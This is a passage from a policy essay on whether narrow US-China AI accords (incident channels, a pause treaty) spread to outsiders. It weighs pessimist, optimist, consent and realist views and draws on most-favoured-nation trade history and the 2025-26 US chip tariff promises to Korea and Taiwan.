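Cooperation is worthwhile until month 18.9, well short of Plan A's five years. If the agreement also commits both countries to the same safety research, cooperation remains worthwhile until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8. The example cannot assess later months because it assumes a three-year pause, and a breakout after month 31.8 could not succeed before the scheduled restart. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start.

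These dates depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration, so they are not forecasts. In one version with much higher risks, the agreement is worthwhile only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At first, the leader in that version would rather let a cheating rival get ahead than restart a dangerous race, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, although in the underlying simulation the overtaken leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. The more robust result is that a pause becomes harder to police as chips accumulate. Under the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the governing council could partly remedy this by limiting the world's annual production of AI chips.

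Gan's game has only two countries, so it cannot show whether others would join the pause or how their absence would affect it. But a country outside the agreement would not need to hide its work, and it would be catching up while the founders paused. If Scher and colleagues are roughly right that the next developer would reach the founders' level within a couple of years, the founders would have to bring that country in, or cut off its chips, long before a five-year pause ended. Bringing it in would remove one danger but require more monitoring, because three advanced countries form three pairs of rivals instead of one.

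### Who writes the terms

The main objection to starting small is that the founders will write rules that suit themselves, and later arrivals will reject them. Under the draft treaty, for example, the Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China, and each can veto a decision. If India joined, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve every large Indian training run in person, and either could refuse. Both governments would receive everything the treaty's technical body learned about India's facilities. The Council could amend the treaty without India's agreement and ignore any amendment India suggested.

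In return for joining, India could buy AI chips, would be invited to a review conference every three years, and would pay nothing towards the regular budget, which the Council's members fund. But joining would be hard to reverse. A country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and then surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its chip-making equipment, so a cautious government might prefer to stay out.

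Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that AI changes quickly and that rules are easier to update when few parties have to agree. Unequal terms do not always keep countries from joining. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they use as a model, has 191 parties even though it lets only five of them keep nuclear weapons. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. An AI treaty with a similar record would fail by Scher and colleagues' own standard, since they believe that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone.

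Optimists reply that latecomers can negotiate. The draft names only the first two Council members, and Scher and colleagues expect bargaining to decide who else gets a seat. They accept that the permanent members of the UN Security Council and other powerful countries will join only if it serves their interests. The Netherlands could bargain hard because of ASML. Taiwan also has leverage, but its political status makes a formal seat difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and accept inspections, much as it does with nuclear material. A country with no chip industry and little military power could also ask for changes, but the founders would have less reason to agree.

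Negotiation also has drawbacks for the founders. Each new seat on the Council adds a veto, which sacrifices some of the speed that justified keeping the Council small. And if the founders offer better terms to countries that hold out, others have a reason to wait. Accession rules written in advance could reduce that incentive by setting the same conditions for every applicant, as Nordhaus's uniform price and tariff would. But the founders would then have to guess, before anyone applied, which conditions the most important outsiders would accept.

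## Two further views: that outsiders' consent is what matters, and that precedent has little force

Pessimists and optimists both judge a narrow accord by whether it lasts and whether others join. Other critics object to two parties setting rules that affect everyone, even if the rules are good and the accord holds. Sceptics about precedent think both the fears and the hopes are exaggerated, because governments and companies cite earlier deals only when it helps them.

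### The case for a seat

Washington and Beijing cannot legally impose a duty on Brazil without its agreement, but their choices can still affect it. Suppose they decide which AI failures are serious enough to trigger a warning, and developers in both countries build their monitoring around that list. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the US-China incident mechanism is meant to stop incidents and misunderstandings from escalating into national security crises. The list might therefore omit a fault that shut down banks in São Paulo without alarming either superpower, and no Brazilian would have taken part in the talks to ask for its inclusion.

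Part of the argument is that AI risks cross borders, and it is only fair that people who bear a risk have some say in how much of it others create. The practical part is that a government is less likely to follow a rule it didn't help write, because it has no reputation invested in the rule and can tell voters that foreigners imposed it. This second claim is plausible but hard to prove, because rules written without a country also tend to suit it less well, and that alone could explain why it ignores them.

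Equal terms would not settle this complaint. If the United States sent Brazil every warning it sent China, Brazil would still have no say in what counted as an incident. Smaller developers can make the same objection to a pact between two leading companies, sometimes by calling it a cartel.

García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, made the case for Europe just after the Washington summit. The "N-2" countries are all those other than the United States and China. Europe is a large economy but far behind those two in computing power and frontier models, and she wrote that it has "no seat at the AI table". European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had endorsed slowing the pace of AI nine days earlier, and eight EU states had backed a call at the United Nations for control of frontier models. García Herrero thought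 neither had any effect on the summit. She feared that the two powers would handle incidents between themselves and each lead its own club of countries, leaving the EU to regulate products it does not make.

Her explanation was that Europe has rules but lacks leverage. The EU's AI Act already provides for model evaluation, incident reporting and capability thresholds, but neither Washington nor Beijing is willing to use it. If she is right, Europe will achieve little by asking for a seat on grounds of fairness until it has something the two powers need.

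The same worry returned in November 2026, when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. An article in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, described the three countries as "an informal steering committee for global affairs". It did not mention AI. Its main example was a round of talks on the war in Ukraine that included Ukraine but no European negotiators. The Shenzhen meeting lasted just over an hour and produced little new, according to IPS Journal's *Two and a Half Big Men*, so most of the alarm was about the format. But a critical opinion article, Fair Observer's *Nothing Good Came from the Shenzhen Tripartite Summit*, reported that the three leaders had jointly affirmed the immunity of state officials, contradicting the mandate of the International Criminal Court. None of the three countries belongs to the court. Their statement could not change the court's law, but it is close to what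 defenders of consent fear, which is that a few powers will pronounce on a rule that other countries made.

Middle powers can also try to depend less on the two governments. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can preserve meaningful control over their technology. A country that can work with either side has less to fear from rules written by one of them. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, gives the examples of Australia and Singapore, which signed an American-led declaration on AI supply chains and within days were discussing AI cooperation with Beijing.

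### What a wider forum costs

Including everyone takes time and gives each participant a chance to block the result. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva works by consensus, which allowed India to block its adoption of a ban on nuclear tests in 1996. Supporters had to take the text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority was enough to adopt it.

Negotiators can avoid a veto by removing whatever anyone objects to. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, described the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement against marine pollution. Its members reached consensus by dropping every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased. Downs and colleagues suggested that deep agreements may often have few members because a small group of committed states can set and enforce a higher standard. They said they did not know whether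 states have to choose between depth and wide membership.

Defenders of narrow accords also argue that a crisis line harms nobody outside it. If Washington warns Beijing about a model that has escaped its developer's control, Brazil is no worse off than without the warning, and it is safer if the warning prevents a military misunderstanding. A private line could still hurt outsiders if the two governments used it to agree to keep an incident quiet, or if they stopped reporting to a wider body because they were already informing each other. But these risks are better reasons to ask that serious warnings be shared with other countries than to oppose the line.

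The consent argument is much stronger when an agreement burdens outsiders, as the chip restrictions in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would. A hotline imposes no comparable burden. A shared list of reportable incidents falls in between, since it doesn't burden outsiders directly but may become the standard that developers everywhere follow.

### The realist case against precedent

Realists in international relations hold that states compete for security because no authority above them can protect them. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) defined institutions as the rules that states negotiate for cooperating and competing. He argued that these rules mostly reflect the distribution of power, and that the strongest states write them to keep or increase their share of that power.

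Mearsheimer wrote about whether institutions prevent war, not about precedent. Applied to narrow accords, his theory implies that an outsider gets the terms its power can obtain, whatever the earlier deal was. The Netherlands could win good terms in an AI treaty thanks to ASML's chip-making machines. If Brazil cited the Dutch terms, the founders could refuse without losing much.

He also argued that states care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival. García Herrero's analysis of proposals to slow AI is an example. A slowdown that bound China as well as the American companies would preserve the United States' lead. Beijing has reason to refuse this even if the slowdown would make both countries safer, and an earlier agreement between two American developers would do little to change that.

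Governments do apply principles selectively. On 16 November 2026, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded to a question about the American supply chain declaration by saying that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI, VOA reported. Three days later, Xi joined the three-power meeting in Shenzhen, although Beijing had earlier said that Europe should be at the table for talks on Ukraine. Beijing could reply that a single meeting is not a bloc. Governments can nearly always point to some difference of this sort, so realists expect arguments from precedent to fail against a government that has decided to say no.

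### Shallow agreements and what others copy

Downs and colleagues are sceptical for a different reason, which is that states choose which treaties to sign and tend to choose ones they can keep. They were answering scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues compared this reasoning to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music.

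They defined a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries begin with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them equally. If one cheats, the other punishes it by raising tariffs again for a time. The temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the cuts get larger:

- A 5 percent cut needs a threatened punishment of only two periods.
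- The largest cut that any punishment can sustain is about 37 percent, and the punishment has to last forever.

Many real agreements were shallow by this definition. The SALT II treaty of 1979 between the United States and the Soviet Union required significant cuts in launchers and bombers, but it allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues also cited research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol mainly recorded cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. They accepted some exceptions, such as the START treaty, which cut the warheads it covered by 40 percent. But they doubted that even this cut was as deep as it seemed, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons no longer existed.

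Their argument is about compliance, but it also applies to counting the states that follow an earlier accord. If thirty governments copy a two-party promise to publish safety plans, the promise may have influenced them, or they may have been about to publish such plans anyway. The same doubt applies to the pledges that followed the American and Chinese climate targets of 2014. A better sign of influence would be a government accepting a demanding limit that it had previously refused.

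A recent understanding on military AI shows that it can be hard to judge how deep a commitment is. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement included this. An Atlantic Council analyst told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster, and full compliance might slow it down, so the commitment could be deep. But nobody has published a text that defines "involved", so it may not require either side to change anything. A third government that wanted to cite the understanding would have to rely on Bessent's television interview.

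### How rules and focal points can matter

Keohane and Martin (1995) replied to Mearsheimer as institutionalists in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*. They agreed that states act in their own interest and that power shapes institutions. But they argued that institutions matter even when power and interests are held constant, because they give states information, make promises more credible and link one issue to another. They also pointed out that in 1990 Mearsheimer had expected NATO to decline without a Soviet threat and the European Community to weaken, yet by 1995 both were expanding. John Ruggie, another critic of Mearsheimer, noted that American policymakers had pursued institutional aims after 1945 over the objections of realists at home.

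Keohane and Martin cited work by Duncan Snidal showing that concerns about relative gains should rarely prevent cooperation if there are more than two states or if the absolute gains are large. This argument is weaker for AI than for trade. If the United States and China are the only two serious contenders, as many people in both capitals seem to believe, the realist assumption is fairly close to the truth.

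Both sides of the wider debate cite the history of oil tankers. An international limit on dumping oil at sea failed between 1954 and 1978, with discharges at least three times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and nearly all owners complied. Keohane and Martin cite this as a case where the choice of rule changed behaviour. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost of about $20,000 a day. These explanations are compatible, since the new rule worked largely because it was easier to enforce. But the case counts against the view that the wording of an agreement makes no difference.

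Keohane and Martin also argued that states often want to cooperate but disagree about how. Institutions can then provide "constructed focal points" that make one possible agreement stand out. The idea of a focal point comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate, and a majority of his first sample chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. They only needed to think the other person would expect them there, whether or not they thought it the best place. Schelling thought that precedent works in a similar way, and that one strike settlement often sets a pattern for the next.

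Suppose Brazil and Argentina are negotiating their own AI incident channel. Brazil wants warnings within 24 hours and Argentina within 72, but both would rather have either deadline than no channel.

| Outcome | Brazil gets | Argentina gets |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 3 | 2 |
| 72 hours | 2 | 3 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

If Brazil insists on 24 hours, Argentina can accept and get 2, or hold out for 3 and risk getting nothing. Holding out is better only if Argentina thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that Brazil will give way. If the United States and China had already published a 24-hour deadline, it would not bind Brazil or Argentina, but Brazil could call it the normal standard, and Argentina would expect Brazil to stand firm. Argentina's estimate might then fall below two-thirds, in which case the two countries would settle on 24 hours.

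Focal points therefore provide some of the missing support for the pessimists' claim that one concession leads to another. Once one latecomer has won an exemption, the next can expect the same and hold out for it. Focal points also support the optimists' case, because a standard form or deadline can spread without anyone enforcing it.

But a focal point only helps parties choose between agreements that they all prefer to having none. In the three-developer example, a well-known precedent would not change what C gains by staying out. Other parties also have to be able to see the terms, and in mid-November they could not see the staffing and alert rules of the US-China channel. Realists have an explanation even for the 24-hour deadline. As Keohane and Martin acknowledge, Stephen Krasner argued that the strongest state can settle such questions by itself, so Brazil and Argentina might be following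 the United States because it is powerful rather than because it set a precedent.

### Where the four views disagree

The views overlap, and few people hold any of them in a pure form. Roughly, though, they give these answers.

| Question | Pessimists | Optimists | Defenders of consent | Sceptics about precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does extending terms raise or lower the willingness to deal? | Lowers it | Raises it | Raises it if outsiders helped write the terms | Little effect |
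| Do outsiders want benefits or a voice? | Mostly benefits | Enough benefits to join | A voice | Whichever adds to their power |
| Does the accord's value depend on what outsiders do? | Usually | Less at first, more later | Not mainly | Yes, if they are powerful |
| Can drafting contain the effect? | Rarely | Yes, with good accession rules | Not without a seat | Only while it suits the strong |

Negotiating records would be the best evidence on whether parties are willing to deal. The pessimists' view would gain support if a memo showed that a government cut its offer because it expected others to claim the same terms. The optimists need cases where a founder offered more because it expected the terms to spread. If comparable applicants cited the same precedent and only the powerful ones succeeded, the sceptics would have the better explanation.

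Speeches are poor evidence of whether outsiders want benefits or a say in the agreement, because asking for a say sounds better than asking for benefits. Their choices when they can have only one are more informative. If a government rejected favourable terms because it had no part in writing them, that would support the consent view. Accepting the terms and no longer complaining would suggest that it wanted the benefits. The wide membership of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, despite its unequal terms, counts against the strongest form of the consent view, although other governments had won changes to the American and Soviet draft before they signed.

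The importance of outsiders' conduct probably varies with the subject. Downs and colleagues describe fishing agreements under which governments saw little reason to restrain their own fleets if others were likely to ignore the limits. Fair Observer reports that the United States refuses any nuclear agreement that leaves China free to expand its arsenal. By contrast, a hotline between two countries works whatever a third country does. If the parties to an AI pacing agreement had planned to continue their pause but resumed training soon after an outsider pulled ahead, that would be strong evidence for the pessimists. If they kept to their limits anyway, that would suggest that restraint was worthwhile in itself.

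Testing what drafting can do is harder because, as Keohane and Martin admit, institutions almost never change while everything else stays the same. They suggest looking for cases where power shifted quickly but the rules did not, or where similar shocks hit regions with different rules. Researchers could also compare accords with similar parties and subjects but different clauses on outsiders. If demands were less frequent, or failed more often, under the stricter clauses, that would suggest drafting had some effect. The sceptics would find it hard to explain a weak country using an MFN clause to get better terms from a much stronger partner, if those terms made the partner give up something it would otherwise have kept.

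## Whether automatic equal terms help or hinder the first bargain

Governments have put most-favoured-nation clauses in trade treaties for centuries, so most of the evidence on automatic equal terms comes from trade, though investment treaties and some legal settlements contain similar clauses. In a narrow agreement, the clause lets an outsider benefit without conceding anything in return, which makes the bargain less attractive to whoever grants the benefit. But it also reassures a partner that a rival will not get a better deal later, which makes the partner more willing to sign.

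### What the clause costs and what it protects

Suppose country A owns large computing clusters and offers country B's researchers access to them if B stops its developers from training models above a certain size. Each country that receives access lowers A's payoff by 3, and each country's restraint raises it by 4. Years earlier, A gave country C an MFN promise that covers access to the clusters.

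| Arrangement | Cost of access | Value of restraint | A's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed deal with B | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Unconditional MFN, and C gives nothing | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Conditional MFN, and C accepts the same limit | 6 | 8 | +2 |

Under the unconditional clause, A does better by making no deal. B then gets no access, nobody limits training, and C gains nothing from its promise. The conditional clause can't hurt A in this example, because if C refuses the limit, it gets no access and A still has its +1 from the deal with B.

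A lot depends on how much A loses per recipient. If A lost 1 instead of 3 by giving a country access, it would gain 2 even with C as a free rider, and would break even with three free riders. A probably loses little by copying warnings about AI incidents to another government, apart from the added risk of a leak. It loses a lot by sharing computing time, because two countries can't use the same chip at once. A might also accept the unconditional clause if it thought C would probably limit training anyway. If A loses 3 per recipient, it breaks even when there is a 50 percent chance that C will limit training.

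B worries instead that A will later give another party better terms. Suppose B gains 5 from access and loses 3 from restraint, so signing leaves it 2 better off. A year later, A gives C faster access in exchange for something else. C's laboratories pull ahead, B's access is now worth only 1, and the deal leaves B 2 worse off. If B thinks this is more likely than not, it should refuse to sign. An MFN promise from A to B removes the problem, because B would get the faster access too.

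Bagwell and Staiger, in *Multilateral trade negotiations, bilateral opportunism and the rules of GATT/WTO*, call this danger "bilateral opportunism". They cite Schwartz and Sykes's argument that a country offers less for a concession if a later deal could erode the concession's value, so governments make fewer worthwhile deals. But the promise that persuades B to sign also makes A's next negotiation harder, because A must improve B's access whenever it improves C's.

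Bagwell and Staiger also showed that MFN doesn't fully protect countries outside a bargain. In their model, a home country buys one good from two foreign countries and sells them another. When the home country and one foreign country cut their tariffs on each other's goods, the other foreign country also gets the lower home tariff through MFN. But it pays more for the home country's exports, because the first foreign country now buys more of them. The higher price can hurt it more than the lower tariff helps. The model rules out such losses only if the bargain also satisfies reciprocity, meaning that each participant's imports and exports change by the same amount, which keeps world prices unchanged.

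A further problem arises when pairs of governments bargain one after another under MFN. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Backward Stealing and Forward Manipulation in the WTO*, found that the governments then fall short of the best joint outcome unless other rules constrain them.

Reciprocity in this sense doesn't carry over to AI accords, because they have no equivalent of a world price for negotiators to hold steady. The warning about MFN still applies, since B could fall behind if A and C pooled their best researchers, even if B had the same access to A's clusters as C.

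Trade rules also let a government complain that another government's lawful action has destroyed the value of an earlier concession. Bagwell and Staiger mention a European complaint of this kind against parts of a US-Japan semiconductor agreement. In 1988, a trade panel found that Japan had broken the rules by restraining low-priced chip exports to other countries. The panel relied on the ban on export restrictions, not on MFN, but the case shows that an outsider can successfully challenge part of a two-party technology agreement when a suitable rule already exists.

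### The treaties of 1860 and 1923

The best-known chain of MFN bargains began with a treaty between Britain and France. Richard Cobden and Michel Chevalier negotiated it secretly in late 1859, and the two governments signed it in January 1860. France reduced duties on goods such as steam engines and leather, and Britain reduced them on wine and fashionable French goods. Each side also promised the other MFN treatment. Britain applied its cuts to every country, but France kept a higher tariff for countries without a treaty, so other governments had a reason to negotiate with France. Belgium signed in 1861 and the German customs union in 1862, and dozens of treaties followed across Europe.

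Unconditional MFN evidently didn't stop governments from making deals. Accominotti and Flandreau (2006), in *Does Bilateralism Promote Trade?*, asked whether the deals achieved anything. They assembled a database of nineteenth-century trade and compared ten economies, the United States and nine leading European traders. They measured protection by customs revenue as a share of imports, and openness by imports as a share of national income.

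World trade grew substantially in the 1840s and faster in the 1850s. Growth slowed after 1860, most noticeably in Europe, where MFN treaties were most common. Protection was already falling before the treaty and fell more slowly afterwards. In the final version of the study, *Bilateral treaties and the most-favored-nation clause* (2008), Accominotti and Flandreau concluded that the treaty network did not expand trade at all.

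Measuring protection by customs revenue makes a country with many import bans look more open than it is, because banned goods pay no duty. Accominotti and Flandreau replied that a constant bias doesn't distort trends, and they showed that protection and openness moved closely together over time. But the bias in the French figures probably changed, because the 1860 treaty replaced bans on British goods with duties. The measure of openness avoids this problem, and its growth slowed too. Negotiators also cut tariffs product by product, so totals may hide larger effects on particular goods. A later study, summarised in SUERF's *The relevance of trade policy*, found that the network had positive effects overall.

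Historians may never settle how much trade the network created, but it shows that a two-party agreement can spread quickly without having much effect, as Downs and colleagues would expect of shallow agreements.

The United States was slower to accept unconditional MFN. From its 1778 treaty with France, it generally used the conditional form, which European diplomats called the American clause. Each time a country claimed equal terms under this form, it had to negotiate what concession would be equivalent. In 1923, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes adopted the unconditional form, and the government included it in a treaty with Germany that December.

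In 1924, the economist Jacob Viner described a drawback of automatic equal terms: countries "deliberately refrain from making concessions" because they would have to extend them to others (quoted in Ludema and Mayda, 2010, *Do terms-of-trade effects matter for trade agreements?*).

After the switch, Congress raised tariffs in 1930, and serious bargaining began only after 1934, when Congress authorised the president to negotiate cuts of up to half. By the end of the decade, the United States had concluded about twenty agreements under unconditional MFN. The Depression and the new law changed too much else for anyone to isolate the clause's effect, but the agreements are evidence against the strong claim that unconditional MFN makes bargaining impossible.

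American negotiators reduced free riding by bargaining over each product mainly with its largest supplier. They could also define products narrowly. In 1904, for example, Germany set a lower duty on large dappled mountain cattle that had grazed at high altitude, which in practice meant Swiss cattle. Drafters of an AI accord could similarly limit a benefit to, say, models that had passed a test only one foreign laboratory offered. The limit would hold only until an outsider met the definition or persuaded a tribunal that it was disguised discrimination.

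### How much free riding costs

The Uruguay Round of trade talks (1986 to 1994) provides better evidence because economists have tariff figures for thousands of products. Its participants belonged to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), since absorbed by the World Trade Organization (WTO), and generally had to extend any tariff cut to all other members.

In the model by Ludema and Mayda, large exporters negotiate for a lower tariff, and small ones wait to receive it without giving anything in return. Suppose an importing country acting alone would charge 20 percent, because the tariff forces foreign sellers to lower their prices. Leaving domestic politics aside, the negotiated tariff falls in proportion to the negotiators' share of exports. If exporters with 90 percent of the trade take part, the tariff falls to 2 percent. If exporters with only 40 percent take part, it falls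 to 12 percent, because the importer gets nothing in return from the other exporters who benefit.

Ludema and Mayda (2013) tested this in *Do terms-of-trade effects matter for trade agreements?*, using the tariffs of more than 30 WTO members. Where the importer could affect world prices, tariffs tended to be lower on products that came mainly from a few exporting countries, as the model predicts. They estimated that negotiations had reduced the average tariff by 22 to 27 percent from the level countries would have chosen alone. Free riding therefore seems to have weakened the bargains without preventing them. Earlier findings were mixed. According to their 2010 working paper, studies of American tariffs had found signs of free riding, but a study of countries that had recently joined the WTO had not.

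None of this shows that negotiators would have done better without MFN. Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu (2021) simulated negotiations without it in *Quantitative Analysis of Multiparty Tariff Negotiations*. They built a model of world trade from 1990 figures for six major economies and five other regions, then estimated bargaining power from the tariff cuts that followed. Seven pairs of countries negotiate over 151 tariffs, first in a version where they must extend each cut to everyone, then in one where each pair can set tariffs that apply only to its own trade.

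| Change from 1990 | With MFN | Without MFN |
|---|---|---|
| Average tariff, weighted by trade | −19.5% | −130.4% |
| World real income | +0.06% | −0.02% |
| Japan's income | +0.10% | +0.32% |
| United States' income | +0.01% | −0.13% |
| Canada's income | +0.02% | −0.49% |
| Australia's income | +0.06% | −1.71% |

A fall of more than 100 percent means that countries subsidise imports from favoured partners. They do this because each pair gains partly at other countries' expense. With MFN, if the United States loses 1 unit by cutting tariffs, the European Union gains 0.59 and all other countries gain 0.98. Without MFN, for the same American loss, the EU gains 0.76 and the others lose 0.44.

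Free riding is still a serious problem under MFN. Countries and regions that did not negotiate received 35 percent of the world's gains, and the round achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain. But exclusive bargains did more harm. Most of the negotiating countries would still have been tempted by them, because they would have expected to gain more from their own exclusive deals than they gained under MFN. Australia, for example, would have expected to gain 0.08 percent from its own deals, but would have lost about 1.7 percent once every other pair had made deals too.

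The comparison is fairly robust. The gap in world income between the two versions has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.53 percentage points, and world income is also higher under MFN if all the countries have equal bargaining power. The results for individual countries are much less certain. For instance, Australia gains in the second version if bargaining power is equal. Bagwell and colleagues also assume that governments maximise national income and bargain only over tariffs, and their model's tariff changes have a correlation of only 0.38 with the real ones.

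The simulation begins with governments that are already negotiating, so it can't show whether two of them would start. Its results also depend on closed deals harming outsiders. If A and B swap market access, C loses customers, and exclusive access to chips would have a similar effect. But when two AI developers slow down for safety, the outsider usually gains. An MFN rule would then have no such harm to prevent, and any benefits it passed to the outsider would only add to the free riding.

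### When exclusion leads others to sign

Outsiders who lose from a closed deal may seek a deal of their own. The economist Richard Baldwin called this the domino theory of trade blocs. Baldwin and Rieder explain in *A Test of Endogenous Trade Bloc Formation Theory on EU Data* that a new bloc diverts trade from exporters outside it, and those exporters press their governments to join.

Suppose A and B form a bloc, and an outsider loses 2 in trade for each member. Joining does political damage because it exposes protected industries to competition. The damage is 3 for C, 5 for D, 7 for E and 12 for F.

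| Members | Loss from staying out | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | C joins |
| A to C | 6 | D joins |
| A to D | 8 | E joins |
| A to E | 10 | F stays out |

D and E would have stayed out of the original bloc, and they join only because somebody else did. If A and B had extended their tariff cuts to everyone, C would have lost nothing by staying out, and nobody would have joined. WTO rules allow this chain of joining because they exempt free trade areas from the most-favored-nation (MFN) requirement.

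Baldwin and Jaimovich (2012), in *Are free trade agreements contagious?*, tested whether governments sign "defensive" agreements. They used the theory to measure how strongly an agreement between two countries should affect a third through lost trade. *Contagious FTAs* points out that this measure can differ by direction within a pair, since one country may have much more to lose than the other. An earlier study used distance, which is the same in both directions.

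They found contagion in every specification, including those that controlled for other economic and political reasons to sign. They found no support for the rival idea that countries turn to trade blocs because worldwide talks are slow. The study is observational, so an unmeasured influence could have affected several governments at once. However, a general fashion for trade agreements is an unlikely explanation because the measure of contagion is so specific.

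Contagion in trade often produces separate agreements rather than one that grows. If AI accords spread in the same way, C might sign its own pact with A, with different limits and inspectors, while B's pact stayed the same. That could still be better than no limits, but it would give A a lot of influence because A would be the only country in every pact.

### The chip promises of 2025 and 2026

The United States recently tested a weaker kind of equal-terms promise. In 2025, the Trump administration imposed different tariffs on different countries, contrary to the MFN principle, and then offered reductions in individual deals. Britain obtained a general rate of 10 percent in May. In July, Japan agreed to 15 percent and pledged a large investment, and the European Union and South Korea agreed to the same rate within about a week. Britain's 10 percent did not become the standard, probably in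 part because the United States could point to its roughly balanced trade with Britain.

Semiconductors were a separate matter because the administration was still preparing tariffs on them. Japan's chief negotiator, Ryosei Akazawa, announced in July 2025 that Washington had promised to treat Japan no worse than other countries on chips and medicines. The EU got a written ceiling of 15 percent on chip tariffs in August.

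South Korea also wanted protection, mainly against Taiwan, its largest competitor. In October, its government said it had secured chip tariffs no less favourable than Taiwan's. The next day, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick denied that the deal covered chips, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Commerce Secretary* (2025).

The two governments settled on a text in November. In the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025), Washington stated that it "intends" to give Korea terms "no less favorable" than it may offer in certain other deals. The promise has several limits:

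- It covers only future agreements, so Korea can't use it to claim the ceiling that the EU already had.
- The other agreement must cover at least as much chip trade as Korea's.
- The United States decides whether it does.

The Korea Economic Institute's *What the Updated U.S.-Korea Trade Terms Signal for Investors and Policymakers* noted that an earlier announcement had promised treatment no worse than that given to "any other country".

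Taiwan reached its own understanding with Washington on 15 January 2026. The United States confirmed that Taiwan would get preferential treatment under the chip tariffs, and Taiwanese companies were to invest much more in America, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. The next day, Lutnick warned that Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers could face tariffs of up to 100 percent unless they committed to producing more in the United States (Yang, 2026). South Korea's presidential office responded by citing the "no less favorable treatment" principle, according to The Financial News' *U.S. Semiconductor Tariffs Take Shape* (2026).

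The meaning of equal treatment was not obvious. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Planned U.S. chip tariffs to tie exemptions to local production* describes Taiwan's terms as a formula. While a company is building an American plant, it can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the tariff. Once the plant is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times. A company building capacity for 100,000 wafers a year could import 250,000 a year during construction and 150,000 afterwards, and a company that built nothing would get no quota.

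Washington reportedly expects to apply the same formula to Korea. The terms would be formally equal but would probably cost Korea more, because its memory-chip makers depend on very large clusters at home to keep costs down, whereas Taiwan's TSMC benefits from plants near American customers. Stan (2026), in *South Korea confirms chip investment talks with US as tariff threat grows*, described the promise as parity, not exemption. In practice, it seems close to conditional MFN, because Korea gets the terms only if its companies make a comparable investment.

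Korea was still relying on the promise in September 2026, when Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan said that talks were continuing on the understanding that Korea would not be at a disadvantage (The Korea Times, *Chip tariff talks with US based on understanding Korea won't be disadvantaged*, 2026). He added that Washington had not said when it would announce the new chip tariffs.

By then, the general tariffs had lost their original legal basis, because the US Supreme Court had ruled in February 2026 that the emergency powers law the administration had used did not authorise tariffs. The chip promise survived because chip tariffs rely on a different law, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which concerns national security.

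The 15 percent cap also survived, though less securely. On 25 November, the trade representative proposed new tariffs on 14 economies for producing more than the market needed, this time under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea retains 15 percent tariff cap for now, brushes aside U.S. warning* reported that countries with separate deals would not pay more than the caps in those deals. But the same newspaper's *U.S. takes aim at Korea’s chip expansion, threatens tariffs* reported that Washington had also proposed considering up to 25 percent for Korea if it found Korea's commitments insufficient. Comments are due by 5 January 2027, with a hearing on 25 January. In The Korea Times' *Korea challenges US claims of state-led manufacturing overcapacity* (2026), Kim said the United States had reaffirmed that it would respect the bilateral deal when setting the final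 rate.

The promise to Korea didn't prevent a bargain with Taiwan two months later. This is weak evidence against the pessimists, because Washington had drafted the promise so loosely that it could expect to concede little under it. A promise with a definite rate and an independent judge would have protected Korea more, and might have made Washington more careful about what it offered Taiwan.

### When trade law could reach an AI accord

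Most AI safety accords grant no trade benefits, so trade law has little to do with them. Mutual recognition of model tests is an exception. If Japan and Britain accepted each other's compulsory safety tests but not Brazil's, a Brazilian developer would need a second test to sell in Japan.

Online access to a model is probably a service under the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Article II requires each member to treat services and suppliers from any other member, immediately and unconditionally, at least as favourably as "like" ones from any other country. On its own, Article II would give Brazil a strong argument that Japan should accept Brazilian tests too. Japan would reply that a Brazilian model is not "like" a British one if nobody has tested it to a comparable standard.

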